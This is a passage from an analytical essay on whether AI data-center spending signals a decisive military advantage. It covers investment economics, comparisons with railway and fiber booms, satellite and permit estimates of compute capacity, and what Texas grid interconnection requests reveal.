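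So far, Anthropic has covered its spending mostly with revenue from customers. According to Mowshowitz, it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and still holds $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised. But its compute commitments assume much higher sales in later years. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic must keep paying for the capacity.

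### Building as insurance

Companies also build because they fear what will happen if they don't, and most of these fears are commercial. Google's search advertising brought in $63.4 billion in the third quarter, but its growth slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third. Gerut quotes an investment manager on the fear that AI is "cannibalizing the franchise". If owning more computing power made Google 10 percentage points less likely to lose half of its search revenue, that extra capacity would be worth about $13 billion a year, even if AI never became a decisive weapon. Jassy likewise told investors that Amazon has to invest to keep its lead in cloud computing.

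According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. This is a fear of losing business, but it would lead Anthropic to buy the same chips as a company that hoped to win a war.

Governments have reason to build data centers even if they think AI is unlikely to be a decisive weapon. Building one unnecessarily costs little, because the owner can rent it out if AI proves to be a general-purpose technology. If failing to build would be 20 times as bad as building unnecessarily, a government should build once it thinks AI is more than about 5% likely to be a decisive weapon. Few governments could confidently put the probability lower than that.

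Phillips-Robins and colleagues make this kind of argument for democracies. They think the countries hosting the buildout will decide who controls AI, and that authoritarian states would use a lead for repression at home and military dominance abroad. They also expect the data centers to be lucrative, so their advice is fairly sound whether AI turns out to be a decisive weapon or a general-purpose technology. A government that followed it would show only that it was unsure which to expect.

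More generally, spending might not show whether AI will be a decisive weapon or a general-purpose technology. How much a company or government builds depends on its costs, the revenue it expects and how likely it thinks AI is to become a decisive weapon, not directly on whether it will. A builder that can't yet tell which case it is in can't spend differently in the two, so its spending is equally likely in both (a likelihood ratio of 1), however large it is.

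This stops being true when builders learn something that outsiders don't know. An AI laboratory that had tested a startling unreleased model might order more chips, and the order would be some evidence of what it had learned. Revenue might also be evidence. If rapid technical progress is more likely in a superweapon regime, and better models attract more customers, companies in that regime would have somewhat more money and more reason to build. Both effects raise the likelihood ratio above 1. But a laboratory that had found a more profitable product would also order more chips, and rapid progress is quite possible in a general-purpose regime.

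### Railways and telecom fiber

Earlier booms show how much investors will put into a technology for profit alone. During Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, spending on railways peaked at roughly 7% of national income in 1847. Share prices had already started falling in 1845, and by 1850 they were down by more than half. The railways survived, though, and the network grew from about 2,000 miles of track in 1844 to about 6,000 in 1850.

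The American telecom boom of the late 1990s was smaller, and its capital spending peaked in 2000 at a little over 1% of gross domestic product (GDP). Telecom companies laid huge amounts of optical fiber, partly because many people in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. It was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic grows about 2,000-fold if it doubles every 100 days, but only 8-fold if it doubles every year. When the boom ended, most of the new fiber lay unused, and several of the companies that had laid it went bankrupt, including WorldCom in 2002.

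AI spending falls between these two. In June 2026 Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that the largest American technology companies would spend about $670 billion that year, or 2% of US GDP. The newer plans of $720 billion to $740 billion come to about 2.2%, and a trillion dollars in 2027 would be around 3%. The comparison is loose because the companies build partly abroad.

It also understates how quickly AI spending has to pay off. A railway cutting can last a century, while Alphabet says that about 65% of its recent spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. Investors who put 2% of GDP into chips therefore have to earn it back much sooner than if they had put it into track.

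The railway and fiber booms show that a general-purpose technology can attract this much money, but not how often that happens, because they are famous for being so extreme. An analyst who gave the present buildout only a 10% probability if AI is a general-purpose technology would have to explain why British investors put three times as large a share of their economy into railways.

### Spending too much to be commercial

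Someone who thinks the buildout is informative can accept nearly all of this and still look for spending that commercial motives can't explain. If companies spent more than they could earn back under any plausible sales forecast, they would have to expect some other benefit, and a decisive advantage is the obvious candidate.

Shareholders' reactions provide some evidence for this. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% the day after it reported its results, and Meta's fell 7% (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). Neither company cut its spending plans for the year. Alphabet expects to spend significantly more in 2027, while Meta raised the bottom of its range for 2026 and said it would keep investing aggressively. Meta is also creating a new class of shares so that it can raise money without weakening founder Mark Zuckerberg's control. A founder who can't be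 outvoted could spend for years on something that ordinary investors wouldn't fund.

A rough test is to compare current revenue with the revenue needed to recover this spending. Suppose all four companies divide their spending as Alphabet does, with 65% for equipment that lasts six years and 35% for buildings, which might last 20. To recover $730 billion with a 10% annual return, they would need about $140 billion a year, after running costs, for the first six years. If running costs are a fifth of revenue, they would need about $175 billion a year in new sales.

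The three cloud businesses' annual revenue is about $157 billion higher than a year ago. Meta's annual revenue, nearly all from advertising, has grown by another $53 billion, partly because of better AI. So sales are growing about as fast as a year of such spending requires, and most of the growth came from data centers that the companies paid for when they were spending much less.

These figures make the companies' AI business look stronger than it is, because part of the cloud growth has little to do with AI, and part of Google's came from selling chips outright, which brings in money only once. Even so, the spending in 2026 does not look too large to be explained by commercial motives.

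The test would be easier to fail in 2027. A trillion dollars of spending would require about $240 billion a year in new sales. Cloud revenue at the three companies is running at about $440 billion a year, after growing 56% in the past year. Another year of 56% growth would add about $245 billion, just enough. If all three grew by 40%, about the rate Amazon projects for AWS, they would add only $176 billion. Another year or two of rising spending and slowing sales growth would make the commercial explanation much harder to believe.

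Even then, a decisive prize would not be the only possible explanation, because bubbles also push spending past any reasonable return. Railway and telecom companies built more than their customers would pay for, and their investors were hoping for dividends. Managers may also overbuild because they like running large companies, or because each expects to win the same customers. The fall in Alphabet's shares had other causes too, including disappointing advertising sales. Gerut quotes one analyst who called it a "how do we pay for it" problem rather than a lack of demand.

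### What investors know

Even if an observer could rule out a bubble and prove that investors were paying for a decisive advantage, this would only show what investors believe, and they can be wrong about a technology. Telecom companies misjudged internet traffic, even though engineers could already measure it. Whether AI will be a decisive weapon is much harder to know, because it depends on systems that nobody has built and on how well other countries can defend themselves.

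This calculation combines the two replies, again with invented numbers. Suppose investors would believe in a decisive prize 60% of the time in a superweapon regime and 40% of the time in a general-purpose regime. If spending perfectly reflected that belief, its likelihood ratio would be 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, and an analyst who gave the superweapon regime a 20% probability would raise it to about 27%. Even more spending could not raise her estimate further, because spending is evidence only of what investors believe.

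Bubbles make heavy spending weaker evidence of a superweapon regime. If excessive spending occurs 80% of the time when investors believe in the prize and 50% of the time when they don't, its probability is 68% in a superweapon regime and 62% in a general-purpose one. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.1, and the analyst's probability of a superweapon regime ends up at 21.5%.

Someone who thinks investors have foresight would use different numbers. Suppose investors believed AI would be a decisive weapon 90% of the time when that was true and only 10% of the time when it wasn't. If their spending perfectly revealed their belief, it would have a likelihood ratio of 9 and would raise the analyst's probability from 20% to 69%. The disagreement is therefore about how well the people paying for data centers can foresee what AI will do.

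The four companies do not agree. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that companies and governments are building data centers with the single goal of creating transformative AI, but that does not fit Amazon, the largest spender of the four. Jassy expects six to eight comparable leading models to coexist within two or three years, with most businesses using several of them, which is close to the general-purpose regime. Fitzgerald, who counts how often each company mentions superintelligence when presenting its results, found no mentions from Amazon or Google. This is weak evidence, since executives tell investors what investors want to hear, but Jassy's forecast at least fits his business of renting computers to everyone.

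Anthropic is one of Amazon's largest customers. The two companies have a cluster of AI chips at New Carlisle, Indiana, with more computing power than every major publicly reported AI data center in Europe combined. Amazon can justify its share of the cost by the rent Anthropic pays, and Anthropic can justify the rent by the hope of AI that improves itself. Counting the chips on the site would not show which company is right.

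## What satellite images and permits show about data centers

Outsiders can't count the chips at New Carlisle, so researchers estimate the number, mostly from photographs of the buildings and the equipment around them. The research organization Epoch AI keeps a public database of such estimates. In late November 2026 it covered 96 AI data centers with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, the electrical power available to their computing equipment. With cooling and other overheads, these sites can draw 19.6 gigawatts, while New York City's demand peaks at about 11. New Carlisle had the most IT power, at 1.037 gigawatts.

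If the estimates are reliable, a government can check a rival's buildout without the rival's cooperation. It gets more warning if the evidence appears earlier in construction.

### Finding and recognizing a site

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a search that usually begins with text, such as a company announcement, news story or social media post. The researchers learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from the *New York Times*. They looked through images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and saw that the buildings there matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. They find other sites by accident, as when they were looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, and came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park.

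From above, a data center can look like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI tells them apart by a combination of features. Modern AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually extends outside, where it appears as rectangular units with fans on top. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows beside the building. A substation also sits nearby. In the United States it looks like a gray slab covered with boxes and cables, but in China a building often encloses it.

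Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are frequent enough to show when land was cleared and buildings appeared. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires much sharper commercial images, in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less.

Permits show some details that satellite images don't. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data center normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often install enough backup generators to run the whole site at peak demand, but the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup power. An application may also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings, so it can reveal construction that hasn't begun. But plans change, and many local governments, especially outside the United States, don't post permits online.

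### From fans to chips

Computers turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the amount of cooling at a site indicates how much power its computers can use. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. The next step is a simple formula:

*IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units / cooling overhead*

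The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates the whole facility's power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators, unless it has evidence for a different figure.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit document lists their capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. The industry usually counts three gallons per minute as one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit figure converts to 48,160 tons, or 211.7 megawatts, which is within 1% of the model's estimate.

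The match supports the estimate of cooling capacity but not the conversion from cooling to IT power. If the computers needed all of that cooling, and the overhead were between 1 and 1.2, the building would have 175 to 210 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026), the database entry for the site, lists only 79 megawatts per building. Google may have installed spare towers for hot days and repairs. If 79 megawatts is right, an estimate based only on the towers would be more than twice the true figure.

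The number of chips follows from the IT power:

*number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)*

Server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips, and IT overhead covers the other computing equipment in the building. For servers without Nvidia chips, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' power by 1.74 to account for both. If each chip drew 1,000 watts, 79 megawatts would supply about 45,000 chips.

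Chips differ greatly in speed, so Epoch AI converts them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. One unit is the peak 8-bit performance of an Nvidia H100 chip, about 1.98 quadrillion operations per second:

*H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)*

If each of the 45,000 chips were twice as fast as an H100, the building would have about 90,000 H100-equivalents.

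A photograph of the roof does not show which chips are inside. When no company has disclosed them and no permit lists them, Epoch AI infers the type from what the owner had probably bought by the previous quarter. The type matters a lot in the Omaha entry, where each building has the same estimated power but the later ones have, or are likely to have, much faster chips.

| Omaha building | Opening date | IT power | Computing capacity added |
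|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 megawatts | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 megawatts | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 megawatts | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 megawatts | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 megawatts | 401,000 |

Epoch AI projected that the fifth building would have ten times the computing capacity of the first on the same amount of power, so most of Omaha's projected growth depends on assumptions about future chips. Construction of the last two buildings had not started when Epoch AI made these projections.

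Epoch AI also publishes a cost estimate for each site, but it calculates this by multiplying the site's IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, so the estimate is not separate evidence of what the company spent.

### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it puts a site at 100 megawatts, there is about an 80% chance that the true figure is between 71 and 140 megawatts.

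Epoch AI learned the actual cooling capacity of two sites, and its estimates were almost exact. Where it had some other figure for comparison, such as the power implied by a known number of chips, its model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure. These results probably slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted it using the same comparison data. Judging by manufacturers' specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity could be double or half the predicted figure, depending on how the operator runs it, although Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice.

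The researchers can also misidentify equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, which evaporate water, and their cooling model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. They corrected the mistake after realizing that this was far too much for a building of that size. The model does not cover some standard Amazon buildings because they have no obvious fans outside.

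Using several kinds of evidence reduces the risk of such errors. For OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power per building, some from direct reports and others from its own models of cooling and chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147.

Epoch AI estimates that on December 3, 2026, its data-center database included 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the world total is also an estimate. Coverage has grown quickly from November 2025, when the database started with 13 American sites and about 15% of world capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

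The capacity missing from Epoch AI's data is not necessarily secret, because Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and leaves out most sites that opened before 2024. It also still covers the United States better than other countries, which could mislead a government comparing rivals. A country with few entries might have few data centers or just publish few documents about them.

### Checking what companies say

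The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares photographs of two sites with what companies and public authorities said about them. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the two projects are not fully independent.

Khazna announced on October 15, 2024, that it had begun building a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A Sentinel-2 satellite image from the day before confirms this. Even at ten meters per pixel, it shows a new perimeter with disturbed ground inside.

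On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows that builders had not finished the foundations. In late May and June they still seemed to be laying concrete slabs, and the steel was nearing completion only around August. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

Khazna's schedule also slipped. In October 2024 it expected the data center to be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it was giving December 2026 as the date for the first phase. A foreign government that relied on the original announcement would have expected the computing capacity more than a year too early.

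The other site is Colossus, the data center that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. According to the federation, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After residents complained, xAI started removing the extras. In July it received approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

The Memphis photographs came from a flight commissioned to look at the turbines. Few governments could send a plane over a rival's data center, but the federation thinks a satellite image could have shown the same thing.

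The study also used images to estimate the site's power supply. The local utility had said that one substation would provide 150 megawatts. The author saw another substation of about the same size and inferred that it would supply about 150 more, which agreed with the utility's announcement. Epoch AI's estimates for the site ranged from 200 to 500 megawatts, which includes the published figure of 300 but is too wide to be much use on its own.

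### Construction delays seen from above

In April 2026 the *Financial Times* reported a similar check on U.S. projects, using data from the satellite analytics company SynMax. It found that nearly 40% of data centers due that year risked falling behind schedule. Builders had not broken ground on 60% of those due in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. Industry executives blamed permits, local opposition and shortages of workers, power and equipment. Major projects involving Microsoft and OpenAI would be more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*.

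SynMax records when builders clear the land and put up the first structure, then uses data from earlier projects to estimate when the site will open. One building in SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* was due to open on June 30, 2026. Workers cleared the land in September 2025 and began the first structures in March 2026, and SynMax's median estimate for the opening was April 2027. SynMax expected another building to open in May 2027, seven months ahead of schedule.

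OpenAI, Oracle and two other companies told the *Financial Times* that their projects were on schedule. One of the disputed sites is a ten-building campus in Shackelford County, Texas, where Oracle will install chips for OpenAI. Tom's Hardware reported that images from early April showed six cleared plots, with signs of development on only one. But Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) describes a mid-April image with steel framing on three buildings and roofing on one. The analysts evidently disagreed about how much had been built.

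They still reached similar conclusions about the schedule. SynMax thought 2027 was the realistic date for the first building. A state filing says the building's construction will finish in February 2027, and Epoch AI adds six months for installing and testing equipment, which gives August 2027. The developer, Vantage, had promised delivery in late 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) points out that "delivery" meant handing the completed building to the tenant, not having the chips running. Companies and analysts can therefore disagree about a delay partly because they mean different events. In this case, though, the completion date in the filing is later than even the promised handover.

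Other estimates of delays are higher. The Oxford Smith School found that up to half of planned AI data centers were behind schedule, and several news outlets reported that half of the American capacity due in 2026 faced delay or cancellation. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) dispute the claim about American capacity in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, also tracks construction by satellite. Over six months, its forecast of what hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1%, and its forecast for leased data centers changed by less than 5%.

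Critics of the alarming figures on data-center delays argue that they give too much weight to speculative announcements. For instance, a project called Data City was supposed to have 5 gigawatts, including 300 megawatts in 2026, but satellite images showed no sign of construction. This is a huge delay only to someone who believed the announcement.

Knuhtsen and colleagues agree that some serious projects are late, citing missing cooling equipment as evidence. A New Jersey data center for the cloud company Nebius was supposed to reach 100 megawatts by the end of 2025. The shell went up very quickly, but only about 25 megawatts were running when an image from December 15 showed workers still installing the chillers for the second 25.

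SemiAnalysis and SynMax both sell such data, so each benefits from appearing better informed than the press. Their findings may also be compatible. 40% of projects could be late with little change in total year-end capacity if many slip by only a few months, or if the late ones are mostly small or speculative. For a government judging a rival's strength, total capacity matters much more than the number of missed deadlines.

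### How much warning construction gives

Among the sites Epoch AI tracked in 2025, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. The shortest time, for xAI's second Memphis project, Colossus 2, was still a projection. The Federation of American Scientists says a data center typically takes 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, while Knuhtsen and colleagues say it can take more than four years from the purchase of the land.

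The federation lists the stages an observer can follow: site clearing, hall layout, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, installation of power and cooling equipment, and commissioning, when the operator tests everything before opening. The interior is briefly visible before the roof goes on, and the layout of the foundations may show how many rows of computers the building will hold.

Cooling equipment gives the best visual estimate of a data center's power use, but builders install it near the end of construction. At Google's Omaha site, land clearing began in November 2021, more than two years before the first building opened. Builders started the third building's roof in March 2025, and by October only two of its cooling towers had fans. Epoch AI estimates that the building opened in June 2026. An observer with satellite images but no permits could therefore have known for years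 that Google was expanding the site, but would have had only about eight months' notice of how much power the third building would use.

Epoch AI's early forecasts show how well analysts can predict these dates. In November 2025 it expected five American sites to pass one gigawatt of total power by July 2026. A year later, its figures put New Carlisle and Colossus 2 clearly above that mark. Abilene, with 824 megawatts of IT power, was close to it or just past it. Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, Georgia, which Epoch AI had called borderline, was probably short of it, with 636 megawatts of IT power. Meta's Prometheus was not among the five largest sites, which puts it below 473 megawatts of IT power unless the database now splits it into several entries.

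Colossus 2 also had 1.1 million H100-equivalents instead of the 1.4 million Epoch AI had forecast for 2026. Epoch AI identified most of the sites that would become the largest but overestimated how fast they would grow. This is only a partial test, because Epoch AI produced both the forecasts and the later figures.

### Seeing heat

An ordinary photograph of a finished data center shows how much equipment the operator has installed but not whether it is running. According to Epoch AI, data centers typically use an average of 60% to 80% of their capacity because of maintenance and idle time. A new one might use much less while its operator waits for chips or power.

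Thermal cameras can help show which equipment is running, because working equipment is warmer than idle equipment. The British company SatVu sells thermal satellite images in which each pixel covers 3.5 meters. The company claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) that these images can show which substations and rooftop chillers are in use, and can reveal a data center's opening days or weeks before its owner announces it.

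SatVu's public example is an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The company says the image distinguishes active parts of the campus from dormant ones (Lagonsin, 2026, *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*). Payload reported in *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* that SatVu had no satellite in orbit at the time, although the company made this sound like an established service. The image was an old one from HotSat-1, whose camera had failed. HotSat-2 launched on March 30, 2026, and SatVu hopes eventually to have enough satellites to photograph a site 20 times a day.

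One picture of a bitcoin mine is limited evidence, and SatVu has a product to sell. But the principle is sound, and regular thermal images could fill an important gap. An observer could tell a newly opened data center from one that was complete but empty, and might see activity rise over time. The method is limited, however, because machines give off heat whether they are mining bitcoin or training an AI model.

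### How small a data center satellites can find

An AI treaty would require inspectors to find undeclared data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that outsiders can find most sites of about 10 megawatts or more if the owners are not trying to hide them. A 10-megawatt site can run roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents and has about a hundredth of New Carlisle's IT power. Smaller sites are much harder to detect.

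A 10-megawatt AI data center stands out because it fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A data center that uses a tenth as much power doesn't stand out, because it can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital, hotel or supermarket.

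The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who tested a program that classifies satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed four smaller ones, all between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to establish a precise limit. Koopmanschap and Barten say that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities not described in public research.

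Finding a data center somewhere in a large country is harder than recognizing one in a set of test images. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find even very large data centers without knowing roughly where to look, because the buildings can be generic. A search would also produce false alarms. If a country had a million large buildings and a program mistook 1% of them for data centers, analysts would have 10,000 buildings to investigate.

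Deliberate hiding makes the limit much less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot completely rule one out, nor can they rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000. Chip records don't rule them out either, because many chips have no known owner. The leading data centers of mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, and Colossus 2 now has 11 times as many. A hidden site could therefore be as large as the leading sites of mid-2024 but much smaller than today's.

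How serious this is depends on how much computing power a decisive AI would need. A hidden site is unlikely to hold a million H100-equivalents, but it could hold 50,000, which might be enough if better algorithms reduced the amount needed. Epoch AI also acknowledges that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a large total.

### What remains out of sight

In late 2024, before most of this work, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz doubted that satellite images could track the spread of computing power. They argued, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, that it is hard to tell from images how many chips a data center has, what kind they are, or how much power they use.

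Epoch AI has since shown that images and permits together can give a useful estimate of how much power a large data center *could* use. Actual consumption will remain hard to measure at least until thermal images become common. Heim and Pilz were largely right about chips. Epoch AI's chip counts depend on company statements or on guesses about which chips the owner had bought, and at Omaha, changing the assumed chip altered the result as much as adding several buildings would. Satellite images work best as one source among several, as the federation recommends.

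Even a perfect count of a data center's chips would often not show who uses them. Companies may plan data centers through obscure subsidiaries, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC, which Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* mentions. AI developers that rent capacity often do not reveal which buildings they use, or how much of each. Epoch AI can date the opening of Google's Omaha buildings to within a few months, but it lists their user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". Satellite images also do not show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

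## What power contracts and grid requests show

The developer of a large data center has to arrange electricity years in advance, which produces requests, studies and contracts with utilities and regulators. Some of these documents exist before anyone clears the land, so they could give earlier warning than satellite images. However, developers ask for far more power than they will use.

### From request to first load

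In the United States, a data-center developer first asks the local utility for a grid connection, stating how much power it wants and when. The request goes on a list called an interconnection queue. Engineers study whether existing lines and power plants can serve the new load (a customer's demand for electricity) and what upgrades it would need. If the developer decides to proceed, it signs an agreement and commits money, and work begins on a substation and connecting lines. Finally, the grid operator approves the site to draw power, and consumption rises as the chips arrive.

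Texas publishes some of the best figures on grid requests. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, tracks requests from customers that want 75 megawatts or more. When these requests first passed 200 gigawatts, in autumn 2025, most of the projects were planned to start by the second quarter of 2028 (Henry, *Large Load Update*). ERCOT is now studying many requests together in a process called Batch Zero. Its chief executive, Pablo Vegas, told state legislators in August that ERCOT will offer each project an amount of power for every year from 2028 to 2032 (Vegas 2026, *ERCOT Update*).

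The times in this table are rough and mostly reflect Texas.

| Step | What an outsider can see | Notice before operation |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Totals for a state or utility, rarely the project | 2 to 6 years |
| Studies | Totals by stage | 1 to 5 years |
| Signed agreement and deposit | Utility totals, some company announcements | Up to 4 years |
| Substation and lines | The site itself, in filings and from above | 1 to 2 years |
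| Approval to draw power | Totals | Months at most |
| First load | Totals | None |

Most of these documents do not identify the project. LLI Radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial tracker, pieces together the history of the Texas queue from slides that give only total megawatts. Texas officials can find out much more. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reports that Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit in August 2026 that requires developers to disclose their owners and finances or risk losing access to the grid. A foreign government would have to infer the same facts from the totals.

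### Power purchase agreements

Companies announce some of their electricity deals. A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract to buy electricity from a particular plant, usually at a price set in advance. Several hyperscalers announced nuclear deals in 2025, some with running plants and others with retired ones, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Data Centers and Energy* (2026).

In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner had closed in 2019. The reactor needed several years of work before it could restart, so the contract was an early sign that Microsoft expected to need a lot of electricity. But it did not show where Microsoft would use the power, because the company meant the purchase to match the consumption of its data centers across a large regional grid. An agreement with a reactor that is already running is even weaker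 evidence of new capacity, since it may only change who pays for the electricity.

### Generating power on site

A developer that can't wait for the grid can install its own gas turbines, as xAI did in Memphis. A site with no grid connection generally falls outside ERCOT's interconnection process, so it doesn't appear in the queue. A project that disappears from the queue may therefore have found a faster way to get power.

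A data center that generates some of its own power also looks smaller in grid requests than it is. *Speed to Power*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report (Kahrl and Frick, 2026), gives the example of a 300-megawatt data center that has 250 megawatts of its own generation and might need only 50 from the grid. An observer who saw only the grid connection would miss five-sixths of its demand.

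On-site power generation leaves other evidence, including air permits, gas pipelines and turbine orders. Orders for large turbines can reveal a project long before it has power because manufacturers have growing backlogs, but small mobile turbines give much less warning because a company can rent them and truck them in.

### Why requests overstate the buildout

A developer often doesn't know which utility can supply it first, so it applies to several and plans to build wherever it gets the best answer. If it applies in three places for a single 1-gigawatt data center, it adds 3 gigawatts to the total requested. Other applicants have no customer yet and hope that a place in the queue will make their land more valuable.

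Applying is also cheap compared with building. Texas now requires a study fee of at least $100,000, while a 1-gigawatt AI data center costs tens of billions of dollars. In June 2026, ERCOT vice president Jeff Billo told ERCOT's board that more than 300 gigawatts of requests had no studies. ERCOT had only minimal information about many of these requests, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*.

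Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* puts the queue at 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 226 in November 2025. By July 28, 2026, it had reached 498 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity use of the United States. About 90% of the requested power is for data centers.

Large customers currently use a tiny fraction of the power they have requested. ERCOT (2026) had approved them to draw 8.9 gigawatts by June, and their individual peaks that month added up to only 4.0 gigawatts, slightly less than in May. Most of the projects are not due to open for years, so these figures don't show that fewer than 1% of requests succeed. But the queue grew almost eightfold in 19 months, and an analyst who treated it as a measure of construction would wrongly conclude that construction had grown as fast.

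Forecasts based on these requests are just as unreliable. ERCOT's basic forecast for peak demand in 2032 was 111 gigawatts, but adding the loads that utilities reported raised it to 368, according to Reuters' *ERCOT sees surge in power demand by 2030s amid data center growth* (2026). American utilities have overestimated demand before, by as much as 130 gigawatts in their five-year forecasts in the 1970s, according to Kahrl and Frick. One reason is that too much capacity has usually done utilities less political and economic harm than too little.

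### From requests to expected load

In a notice to market participants, ERCOT described two ways it had considered correcting its forecast. It could measure how many of the data centers and other computing sites due to be connected by now actually were, or it could count only projects that qualified for Batch Zero. ERCOT recommended the second option, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*.

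Vegas's preliminary Batch Zero data allow a rough correction. Of the 498 gigawatts, 274 lacked a qualifying study, and another 20 dropped out because the developers had not submitted a required computer model of how the site would behave on the grid. That leaves about 205. Of these, 65 gigawatts qualified as "base load", which here means projects far enough along for ERCOT to plan around them. Most of the rest would receive whatever power the Batch Zero study finds the grid can spare.

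Even advanced projects may use less power than they reserve. In June, approved customers drew 4.0 of their 8.9 gigawatts, or 44%. Applying that percentage to the base load gives an estimate of the power these projects will use.

| | Gigawatts | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 498 | 100% |
| Eligible for Batch Zero | 205 | 41% |
| Eligible as base load | 65 | 13% |
| Likely use, at 44% of the base load | 29 | 6% |

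This estimate may be too low. Data centers can take years to reach full capacity, and some of the other 140 gigawatts will go ahead. If developers build a third of that and also use 44% of the power they reserve, the total rises to about 50 gigawatts, or 10% of requests.

A national forecast suggests that 50 gigawatts is high for Texas, at least for 2030. Berkeley Lab expects data centers to use about 11.8% of American electricity by then, up from 4.5% now, according to Marshall (2026), *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*. That is an average of roughly 65 to 70 gigawatts for the whole country, and Texas is unlikely to account for three-quarters of it. It is therefore sensible to divide the Texas queue by at least 10, and probably by more for the next few years.

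Individual utilities can make finer estimates. Santee Cooper, a utility in South Carolina, ran 50,000 simulations of 24 potential customers, varying whether each would come, how large it would be and when it would start. It used the middle result in its forecast. The simulated load later fell by about 220 megawatts because several customers signed contracts and the utility moved them into its ordinary forecast. The simulated figure alone would have shown a decline, even though the demand had become more certain.

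### Deposits and minimum payments

Utilities can make grid requests more informative by charging for them. In a hypothetical case, a grid connection is worth $100 million to a developer that finds a tenant and nothing to one that doesn't. With a fee of $100,000, applying makes sense if the chance of finding a tenant is above 0.1%. If the developer must instead put down a $50 million deposit, which it loses if no tenant appears, applying makes sense only if that chance is above about 33%. The deposit therefore removes mostly the weakest projects.

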